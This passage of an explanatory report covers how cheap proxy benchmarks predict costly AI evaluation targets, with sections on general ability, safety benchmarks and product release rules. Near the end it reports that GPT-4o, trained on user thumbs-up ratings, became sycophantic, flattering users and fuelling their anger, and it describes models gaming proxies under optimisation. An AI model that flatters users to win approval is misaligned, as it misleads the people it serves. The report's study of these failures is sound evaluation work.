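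Similarities between models in the same family can also bias the proxy itself. *M-GATE* (2026) is a multilingual grammar benchmark built from questions that had tricked a panel of five models. Meta's models scored 0.12 higher, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when rescored on questions chosen without using the Meta panel model. DeepSeek's and xAI's models scored 0.07 higher. A test built from one model's mistakes therefore tends to underrate related models, and a line fitted to other families will then predict target values that are too low for them.

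### Relationships within a family or a single model

A relationship between models can also disappear or reverse inside a smaller group. Suppose evaluators have tested two models in each of three sizes:

| Size | Proxy and target, first model | Proxy and target, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40, 30 | 44, 26 |
| Medium | 60, 50 | 64, 46 |
| Large | 80, 70 | 84, 66 |

Across all six models, the correlation between proxy and target scores is 0.97. But within each size, the model that scores four points higher on the proxy scores four points lower on the target, so the slope is −1. This could happen if larger models are better at everything, but training a model of a given size on quiz questions leaves less time for training it on long projects.

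The line through all six points is still useful. It predicts every model's target value to within five points and puts 12 of the 15 pairs in the right order. In each of the three pairs it gets wrong, the two models are the same size. A buyer who could afford only a medium-sized model and chose by proxy score would therefore get the worse of the two.

When a relationship reverses inside every subgroup, statisticians call it Simpson's paradox. The ecological fallacy is the related mistake of using a relationship between groups to draw conclusions about their members. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using data from the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53) because immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was high. But immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than other people (a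 correlation of 0.12). An evaluator would make the same mistake by finding that developers' average proxy and target scores rise together, then using that result to choose between two models from one developer.

A relationship found across models may not hold within a single model as conditions change. Models that write longer answers might solve more problems than other models, but this does not mean that any of them would do better if asked to write more. Kennaway points out that a relationship across a population is compatible with any relationship within its individuals, and cites a simulation in which the correlation within every individual had the opposite sign to the correlation across the population. With only one proxy score and one target value per model, evaluators cannot tell which way the relationship goes within a model. They need repeated measurements of the same model, for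 example with different prompts or at different stages of training.

### What a proxy study has to assume

All of these failures are easier to anticipate when evaluators know why the proxy and the target are correlated. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, provide a framework for studies that cannot afford the ideal experiment, which would train many large models with and without some change. They list four requirements:

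- Statistical validity: the estimate is reliable given the size of the sample.
- Internal validity: the association reflects a real cause.
- External validity: the result carries over to the model of interest.
- Construct validity: the study measures what its conclusion is about.

In their analysis, replacing a hard-to-measure outcome with an easier one mainly threatens construct validity. Comparing models that are already public mainly threatens internal validity, but can also weaken statistical and external validity. Calibrating a proxy on public models combines both practices.

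One threat to internal validity is calendar time. Newer models have better architectures, but their developers have also used more training data that resembles benchmark questions, so a simple comparison with older models cannot separate the two causes. Proxies and targets can rise together over the years for similar reasons. This doesn't matter for prediction while the causes keep changing together. It matters when a developer changes only one of them, and it always matters to someone who wants to improve the target by training on the proxy. (König and colleagues also use the word exchangeability, but for a different assumption: that models with some feature do not differ systematically from those without it in other ways that affect the outcome.)

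Selective publication can also bias predictions for a new model. König and colleagues cite evidence that some developers privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best score. If a benchmark's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score among ten equally good variants will be about 3 points too high on average. A line fitted to models that were each tested once would then predict too high a target value for the published variant.

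Evaluators must also decide whether to combine model families. Combining them gives a larger sample, but it estimates an average relationship, which applies to a new model only if the relationship is similar in every family or the new model is typical. Fitting each family separately avoids that assumption, but with 20 models split evenly across five families, each line would be fitted to only four points.

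A similar problem arises when developers cheaply train small models to predict how a large one will turn out. König and colleagues argue that experiments on small models alone can never establish that the results hold at a larger scale, so somebody has to train larger models and check. The equivalent check for a proxy evaluation is to measure the target directly in at least a few models about as strong as the new one and trained in a similar way.

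## Whether a proxy measures the target or general ability

A proxy can predict a target well across models without measuring anything specific to that target. Strong models do better than weak ones at almost everything, so scores on a medieval history quiz would probably correlate with the share of week-long projects that models finish. The quiz could show whether a new model is generally strong or weak, but not whether it is unusually good or bad at long projects for a model of its strength.

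### Why almost any two tests correlate

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. For benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, the median was 0.79, only slightly higher than the 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Part of the reason is that METR's results cover a wide range of models, from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Epoch AI contrasts this with Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

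In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explained it. AI models that do well on one test also tend to do well on most others, because of a shared component called the general ability factor. Researchers often estimate this factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model.

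General ability alone can produce high correlations between tests. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and an unrelated skill that only that test requires. If general ability contributes three times as much variance as the skill, any two tests will have a correlation of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. That is slightly higher than Epoch AI's median correlation, so a typical pair of benchmarks need not have anything else in common.

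In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for people. Krakauer points out that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so later models are better at everything. The models also learn from overlapping internet text, and developers optimise for benchmarks they already know.

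The share depends on which models and tests researchers include. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. The later group had only four models, so this finding is tentative.

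Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component explains about half the variance in a larger collection of benchmarks, and offers two explanations for it. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or many separate abilities may rise together because customers want them all and developers work on them all. A second, much weaker component is slight evidence for separate abilities. Anthropic's Claude models score high on it because they are good at agentic tasks (such as operating a computer) but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. If the abilities are separate, a developer that stops working on one of them can produce a model that doesn't follow the usual correlation.

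### Holding general ability fixed

A correlation of about 0.7 between a proxy and its target is weak evidence that the proxy measures the target, because benchmarks of different things normally correlate that strongly. Comparing models of equal general ability gives better evidence. Partial correlation does this statistically by subtracting the part of each score that general ability predicts, then correlating what remains.

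Suppose evaluators want to know how often models report honestly on their own work. The target is the percentage of long tasks that a model reports on accurately, and the proxy is a short honesty quiz. The figures are invented.

| Model | General ability | Quiz score | Honest reports (%) | Quiz residual | Reports residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 23 | 12 | +3 | +2 |
| Q | 30 | 25 | 15 | −5 | −5 |
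| R | 40 | 42 | 35 | +2 | +5 |
| S | 50 | 52 | 35 | +2 | −5 |
| T | 60 | 55 | 55 | −5 | +5 |
| U | 70 | 73 | 58 | +3 | −2 |

General ability predicts both quiz scores and honest reports, so their correlation of 0.95 does not by itself validate the quiz. The regression lines are quiz score = ability and honest reports = ability − 10, and the last two columns show the residuals from these lines. Multiplying the two residuals for each model and adding up the products gives 6 + 25 + 10 − 10 − 25 − 6, which is zero. A model that does better on the quiz than its ability predicts is therefore no more likely to report honestly than other models of the same ability.

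Evaluators can get the same answer from the three ordinary correlations, where p is the proxy, t the target and g general ability:

partial correlation = (r_pt − r_pg × r_tg) / √((1 − r_pg²) × (1 − r_tg²))

Here r_pg is 0.98 and r_tg is 0.97. Their product is 0.95, the same as r_pt, so the top of the fraction is zero.

Incremental validity expresses the same idea in terms of prediction. It is how much better evaluators can predict the target when they add the proxy to what they already know, and they usually measure it as the rise in R squared. In the example, the quiz alone has an R squared of 0.90. General ability alone has 0.94, and adding the quiz leaves it at 0.94.

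These adjustments are only as good as the measure of general ability. Suppose true ability has a correlation of 0.95 with each of the proxy, the target and the index evaluators use to measure ability, and nothing else connects the three. Each pair then has a correlation of 0.90, and the partial correlation between proxy and target, controlling for the index, is still 0.47. A modest partial correlation can therefore come entirely from general ability that the index missed.

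### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised this problem for safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, a term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They collected scores for 27 base models (trained only to predict text) and 26 chat models (trained further to follow instructions) on a dozen capability benchmarks. They used the first principal component of these scores, which captured 78% of the variance among base models and 71% among chat models, as each model's capabilities score. They then calculated this score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark, where higher results meant safer models.

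These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safety training | −0.31 |
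| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the benchmarks in the top four rows track capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked capability. They also found that plausible arguments about what a benchmark measures were a poor guide to its correlation with capability.

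Even the choice of scoring formula can affect whether a proxy measures its target or general ability. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On yes/no questions, a model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time gets 0.09. A weaker model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time gets 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that counts only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

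The main objection to the method is that a correlation across existing models reflects how developers have trained models so far. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, so capability and safety training can increase together without either causing the other. The remedy is to calculate correlations within a class of similarly trained models. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ren and colleagues compared base models with chat models and found that some correlations differed in sign. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the correlation with capability was −0.25 among base models and 0.55 among chat models. On CrowS-Pairs, the correlations were −0.32 and 0.18.

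The two versions also report opposite correlations between capability and safety for power-seeking in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games. The correlation is −0.46 in one version and 0.46 in the other, probably because one of them reversed the scale.

A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure safety, because the safety property might itself improve with capability. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures safety, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

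### Whether tests of the same property agree

If safety benchmarks measured distinct properties, two tests of bias should correlate more strongly with each other than with a test of reasoning. Desai and colleagues checked this with their 53 models, after dropping eight of their 56 benchmarks for saturation or formatting problems. Except for tests of summarization, capability tests generally correlated with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure. Rankings on reasoning tests often correlated as strongly with rankings on knowledge tests as with each other. Among safety tests, however, correlations between two tests of bias, or two tests of refusal, were often close to zero or negative.

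In a regression predicting how strongly two benchmarks correlate, sharing a format mattered more than sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Similarly, scores for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark agreed more than scores for gender bias on different benchmarks. A proxy can therefore correlate with the measurement it is meant to predict partly because both use a language model as the grader.

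Some safety tests measured something distinct from general ability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and predicting models' answers to both kinds of test required modeling two separate abilities. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general ability factor from their correlations, and suggest doing so in future work. They also note that a safety concept may have several parts that need not correlate, so weak correlations do not necessarily mean that the tests are bad.

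Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for such parts inside a single score. They used Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, which has results for 81 models. Four of its datasets test whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of these, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse, so they used the fourth, HarmBench, which had 398 usable prompts and a pass rate of 67%.

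If one tendency to refuse explained the results, a single number per AI model should be enough to predict which prompts it passes. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. With one number per model, their best method gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%. This rose to 77% with three numbers per model, one for each type of prompt (direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text). Copyright was the most distinct of the three, probably because reproducing a text depends on having memorised it. Without the copyright prompts, using separate numbers for the other two types improved the predictions by only about one percentage point.

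The difference affects comparisons between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall scores, the developer made a detectable difference on 13 prompts. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on each type of request, a difference remained on only one of them. The developers may still differ in real ways, because the matching used the same prompts and could have hidden those differences. The scores also come from two language models acting as judges. Still, evaluators could not tell from even a perfect prediction of the overall HarmBench score whether a particular model fails by helping with dangerous requests or by reciting copyrighted text.

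### What a proxy adds to general ability

Developers often test models in smaller languages by machine-translating an English benchmark, which is much cheaper than writing a new one. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) calculated the incremental validity of translated MMLU as a proxy for tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. For each of seven pairings of a translation with a local test, they predicted 29 models' scores on the local test from model size and a reading test in the same language, then measured how much R squared rose when they added the translated MMLU score.

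| Local test | Rank agreement with translated MMLU | Rise in R squared | Evidence of a contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 0.128 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 0.076 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 0.041 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 0.009 | Marginal |
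| Estonian exam questions | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 0.035 | Not significant |

Rank agreement is measured by Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The translated test ranked about 91% of pairs in the same order as the Danish citizenship tests, but it added almost nothing to predictions from model size and reading ability. Thellmann and colleagues counted an effect as robust if, among other checks, it stayed significant when they left out each of 17 model families in turn, and the Danish result failed this check.

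A small rise in R squared can account for much of the variation left to explain. For the Estonian school exams, model size and reading ability already gave an R squared of 0.954. Adding the translated test raised it by 0.024, slightly more than half of the remaining 0.046.

Size and reading ability are imperfect measures of general ability, so part of the translated test's apparent contribution could still reflect general ability. To reduce this risk, Thellmann and colleagues also controlled for each model's score on the English original. The translated test still made a significant contribution in six of the seven pairings. The exception was again the test of facts about Sweden. It was the only one with open-ended answers, so the failure could be due to either the local content or the answer format.

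### Separating scale from ability

Model size is easier to measure than general ability, but controlling for size does not fully control for general ability, because models of the same size still differ in how well they do most tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 open models on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.64, and it fell only to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicted.

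Kearns compared three ways of estimating the abilities behind the scores. A latent factor model, which psychologists use for human tests, represents each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that test. It doesn't account for the size of the AI models, so the largest "ability" it finds may mostly reflect size.

Scaling laws predict how a model's performance improves as its size or training compute grows. Observational scaling laws, a later variant, instead use the principal components of models' benchmark scores. They have no separate term for errors specific to one test, so an oddly worded benchmark can distort the ability estimates. The first component also tends to correlate with model size.

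Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches in two steps:

ability = weight × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × ability + test-specific error

The remainder lets two models of the same size differ in ability, and the loading is how strongly a test depends on an ability. In a standard latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, while the two largest factors in the structured model accounted for 41% and 36%. Including size probably didn't cause this split, because Kearns also replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, and a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same result.

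Kearns held out one set of puzzles at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out set to predict the highest 20%. The mean squared error on a transformed scale was 3.56 for size alone, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 1.16 for the structured model. Both methods that used other test scores beat size alone on all 19 sets. The structured model's advantage over observational scaling laws was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single set. Results on other tests therefore improved predictions a lot, but there is little evidence so far that modelling size separately improves them further. All 19 sets come from one benchmark, so predicting scores on a very different kind of test would probably be harder.

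### When a general proxy is good enough

If general ability largely determines the target, a good measure of general ability is a good proxy. Requiring the proxy to also improve on predictions made from general ability (incremental validity) would rule out a cheap and accurate test. In the invented table, general ability alone predicts every model's rate of honest reports to within five points. The ability to finish long software tasks may be a real example, which would explain why people predict it from Epoch AI's index of general capability.

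A proxy that measures only general ability gives the same prediction for every model of the same ability. Even if ability accounts for 90% of the variance in a target, the variation it doesn't explain has a standard deviation about a third as large as the target's, and the proxy contains no information about that variation.

Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, knowledge useful for biological weapons rose so closely with general capability that a general capability index would have ranked most of the models correctly on it. But suppose a developer removes this knowledge from one of two identical models. Their general scores may hardly differ, so the index would give both nearly the same prediction and overestimate the risk from the altered model. If the developer instead gave one model extra training in virology, the index would underestimate that model's risk. Safety evaluations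 often have to detect such differences, because they are meant to measure how a developer's choices changed a particular model.

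## Whether a change in the proxy predicts a change in the target

When developers retrain or adjust a model and its proxy score rises, they often want to know whether the target has improved too. They can't infer this from a correlation across models, because the correlation may come from differences unrelated to what they changed.

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, construct an extreme case, which is easy to adapt to AI models. Suppose half of all models are large, and being large adds α points to both the proxy and the target. Half of the models of each size have had some extra training, which adds 1 point to the proxy but takes 1 point off the target. Both scores also contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation across models is then:

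(α² − 1) / (α² + 5)

If α is 10, the correlation is 0.94, but it comes entirely from model size, which the developer is not changing. If the developer used the proxy to decide whether to do the extra training, they would go ahead with the training and make the model worse.

### Markers that improve while patients do worse

Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are outcomes they measure in place of the one that matters because the results come sooner or cost less. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs encainide and flecainide because they suppress extra heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death in people who have had a heart attack. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) cites this decision as a warning.

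Researchers later ran a randomised trial in patients whose extra heartbeats had already responded to treatment. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991).

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which an association between surrogate and outcome can mislead. Something else may cause both, as when a damaged heart leads to extra heartbeats and to death, so suppressing the heartbeats doesn't repair the damage. Or the treatment may affect the outcome by another route, as the heart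 drugs did by raising the rate of death from irregular heart rhythms. Similarly, training a model to write longer answers might raise its quiz score but also make it run out of budget on long projects.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion to rule out such cases. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing the patient's treatment should not improve their prediction of the outcome. The heart drugs cannot have met this criterion, because fewer extra heartbeats would then have meant fewer deaths.

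The criterion is hard to use. Buyse and colleagues point out that checking it requires a treatment with a clear effect on the true outcome, and researchers who have already shown such an effect no longer need a surrogate. Researchers must also show that the treatment has no remaining effect once they account for the surrogate, but failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

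Buyse and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no criterion with two measures. The individual-level R² measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated across patients, after adjusting for trial and treatment. The trial-level R² treats each trial as one point and measures how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. A single trial gives only one point, which is not enough to show how much the relationship varies.

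They tested the method on four trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, splitting the two largest by treatment centre to get 50 data points. The time until the cancer progressed was a good surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level. In a trial of a treatment for age-related vision loss, they used eyesight after six months as a surrogate for eyesight after a year. The R² values were 0.69 and 0.48, which they considered too low.

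Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* that a surrogate's individual-level association is often high while its trial-level association often falls short of the thresholds researchers set. Trial-level estimates are also unreliable because few trials are usually available. In simulations with 10 to 30 trials, the average estimate was 0.70 when the true trial-level R² was 0.95, and 0.39 when the true value was 0.30.

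### From clinical trials to changes in an AI product

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this approach to AI products. Each product change, such as a new prompt or a different underlying model, corresponds to one clinical trial. The developer measures the change's effect on the proxy with an offline test, and its effect on the target with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. Trial-level surrogacy means that the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the target.

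Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, distinguishes four levels at which a proxy can be valid:

| Level | What researchers compare | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Individual responses | Does the automatic grader agree with people? |
| Cross-system | Different models | Do the benchmark and people rank models the same way? |
| Unit | Users within one experiment | Does the change affect the target only through the proxy? |
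| Trial | Changes to a product | Do effects on the proxy predict effects on the target? |

Developers who validate a proxy usually have evidence only at the output and cross-system levels, but deciding on a change requires evidence at the trial level. Offline tests usually cannot assess the unit level, which is Prentice's criterion, because the proxy scores a model's responses while the target describes what users do.

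Even perfect unit-level surrogacy would not be enough. Schultzberg proves this with an example in which four kinds of change are equally common:

| Effect on proxy | Effect on target per proxy point | Effect on target |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each change affects the target only through the proxy, so Prentice's criterion holds. But a change that raises the proxy by 2 points is as likely to do harm as one that raises it by 1 point, so the size of the proxy effect doesn't help in deciding what to release.

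Prentice's criterion can also fail when trial-level surrogacy is perfect. Suppose every change adds the same amount to the proxy as to the target, but each user's two values also contain separate random errors. The average effect on the proxy then predicts the average effect on the target exactly. But a single user's proxy value is only a noisy sign of what the change did, so knowing which version the user had still improves the prediction of that user's target value.

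Developers therefore need past changes whose effects on both the proxy and the target were measured, and those changes must be exchangeable with the new one. Pooling different kinds of change can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose one kind raises both proxy and target by 3 points on average, another lowers both by 3 points, and within each kind the two effects vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The R² between the two effects is zero within each kind but 0.81 when the kinds are pooled. Schultzberg calls validation across models the extreme case of this mistake, because models differ in ability far more than two versions of one product do.

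### Noise in the record of past changes

Measurement error can also hide a real relationship, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. Schultzberg illustrates it with an invented customer-support agent. Across past changes, the true effects on the proxy have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1, so 4/5 or 0.8 of the observed variance is real. The effects on the share of customer problems resolved have a variance of 0.09. The A/B tests add another 0.09 of error, so only 0.5 of that variance is real. If the true trial-level R² is 0.6, the developer will observe:

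0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Larger experiments would bring this figure closer to 0.6 because they contain less error, but recording more changes would not. Developers can also correct for the error by subtracting its variance from each observed variance. In this example, that is the same as dividing 0.24 by 0.8 × 0.5.

This correction assumes that the two measurements have unrelated errors. If a developer calculates both effects from the same conversations, a chance run of easy customers could raise both. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, the two errors had a correlation of 0.3, and the corrected R² averaged 0.86 when the true value was 0.60. The estimate can also be wrong if the record includes only changes that had already passed a test on the proxy. In another example, this made a true R² of 0.6 appear to be 1.

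### When to release, test or drop a change

With an estimate of the relationship, a developer can calculate the chance that a new change improves the target. Schultzberg's rule is to release the change without an A/B test if that chance is at least 90%, drop the change if the chance is at most 10%, and run an A/B test otherwise. Developers can choose stricter or looser limits.

For the support agent, past changes raised the proxy by 0.5 percentage points and the target by 0.05 on average. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the prediction for a new change is:

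predicted effect on target = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured effect on proxy − 0.5)

The slope of 0.093 already allows for noise in the new proxy measurement. The actual effect varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. A change that raises the proxy by 2 points has a predicted benefit of 0.19 points, but there is a 19% chance that it has no effect or does harm, so it needs an A/B test. For a change that raises the proxy by 4 points, that chance is only 4%, and the developer can release it without a test. Changes in the proxy between −3.02 and +2.94 points need an A/B test.

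The upper cut-off is an example of what medical statisticians call the surrogate threshold effect. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, define it as the smallest effect on a surrogate from which researchers can conclude that the treatment would also work on the clinical outcome. It depends heavily on the strength of the relationship:

| Trial-level R² | Release above | Released | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test |
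|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Like Kennaway's screening rule, this one trusts only extreme scores, and even an R² of 0.9 leaves most changes in need of direct measurement.

The table assumes that the developer knows the true relationship between the proxy and the target. In simulations where at most 5% of released changes were allowed to be harmful or useless, a fifth of the release rules based on 100 past changes exceeded that limit, compared with 6% of those based on 400. Hidden differences between changes are more dangerous. When a fifth of the changes followed a different, weaker relationship, 26% of released changes failed to help, even though the limit was 10% and the estimated R² was almost correct.

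A biased grader can make the proxy move in the wrong direction. Suppose a language model grades the support agent's replies, passing 90% of good ones and failing 95% of bad ones. A new version of the agent raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%, but it writes in a different style, and the grader passes only 87% of its good replies. The measured pass rate falls from 58.55% to 58.3%. Grading more replies would make the measurement more precise but would not remove the bias. The developer can detect the bias by having people grade a sample of replies from both versions.

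Offline tests can also miss how users respond to a change, because they give both versions the same prompts, and people may write different prompts once they have used the new version. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a benchmark and an A/B test can therefore rank two models differently. Deployment simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model, has the same limitation because users wrote those messages to the old model.

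### What happened with real changes

Schultzberg tried the rule on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. Schultzberg excluded tests with faulty randomisation or too few readers and kept one headline change per test, which left 183 changes. The proxy was a language model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how clearly readers could tell from a headline what they would get. The target was the share of readers who clicked.

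About 93% of the variance in proxy effects and 74% in click effects was real rather than measurement noise, but the corrected R² between the two was only 0.023. The cut-off for adopting a headline without a test was an improvement of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test.

Clarity is not what makes people click, so it was a mismatched proxy, and we can infer little about better proxies from this result. The result does show that precise measurement cannot make up for a weak relationship, and that the rule requires direct tests when a proxy is useless. Schultzberg also divided the changes into ten kinds, but each kind had only 9 to 27 changes, so the analysis could have missed a useful relationship within one of them.

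*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger relationship across ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries at the bank Nubank. The two versions that reduced offline failures most, by about 20 to 25 percentage points, also raised customer satisfaction most, by about 37 points. A version that barely improved offline had almost no gain in satisfaction.

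However, Gupta and colleagues used the offline tests to exclude unpromising versions, so they could not see whether customers would have liked any of them. They also compared every version with the same weak starting point, which could only look up articles and transfer customers to a person. An error in measuring that starting point would shift all the comparisons in the same direction. The results are good evidence that the tests can detect large improvements over a poor system, but weaker evidence that they can show which of two good versions is better.

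A proxy can also rate a proposed change before anyone builds it. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model rated the correctness of proposed product strategies, and its ratings correlated at 0.74 with the results of later A/B tests. That is an R² of 0.55, so a developer would still need to test many of the proposals.

### Audits after the rule is in use

Once a developer starts using such a rule, A/B tests cover only the changes between the two cut-offs. The developer no longer learns how changes with large proxy improvements affect the target. If those improvements stop helping users, the results of the remaining tests may barely change.

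Schultzberg simulated a developer who considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period onward, proxy improvements beyond 2 points reduced the benefit to users, as could happen if developers found ways to raise the score without improving the product. The developer released about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them did not help, three times the promised limit. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations.

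The developer can address this by running A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the rule would release anyway. The sample should be random because auditing only suspicious changes would give a distorted picture of the rest. In the simulations, auditing 40% of these changes detected the problem 96% of the time, typically within three or four periods. Harmful or useless releases after the relationship broke down fell from 59 to 23 per simulation. Audits don't have to delay a release, because the developer can keep a small share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

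### Training and selecting on the proxy

The relationship between a proxy and its target is especially likely to change when developers optimise for the proxy. The mildest form of optimisation is selection, such as making 100 versions of a model and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. If the scores are normally distributed, that version will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the proxy. With a correlation of 0.5 between proxy and target, it will still be above average on the target, but only by about 1.25 standard deviations.

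Repeated adjustment also weakens the release rule's guarantee. In the support-agent example, about 5% of released changes fail to help, because many score well above the cut-off. A team that keeps adjusting a change until it just passes will release mostly changes near the cut-off, where the risk of failing to help is close to 10%.

Training on the proxy can make it an even less reliable predictor of the target, because the resulting models may be unlike any that developers used to check the relationship. For example, users may approve of an answer because it is correct or because it agrees with them. If models differ mainly in how often they are correct, approval is a good proxy for correctness. But training a model to win approval can make it agree with users more often, which raises approval without making its answers more accurate.

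Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they score well on a set of reward signals. In an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

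The tests before release had not revealed this. OpenAI treats its offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful a model is, and they generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company chose to rely on the positive results from users. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

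A rule for predicting A/B results from offline tests would not have prevented this, because the A/B results were misleading too. They were the criterion measurement, but the target was whether the model served its users well. OpenAI's A/B measures include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that it had added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

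The new reward signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed the use of memory and included more recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, even accurate predictions for each separate change would have missed the combined effect. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good.

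## Predicting expensive capability tests from cheap ones

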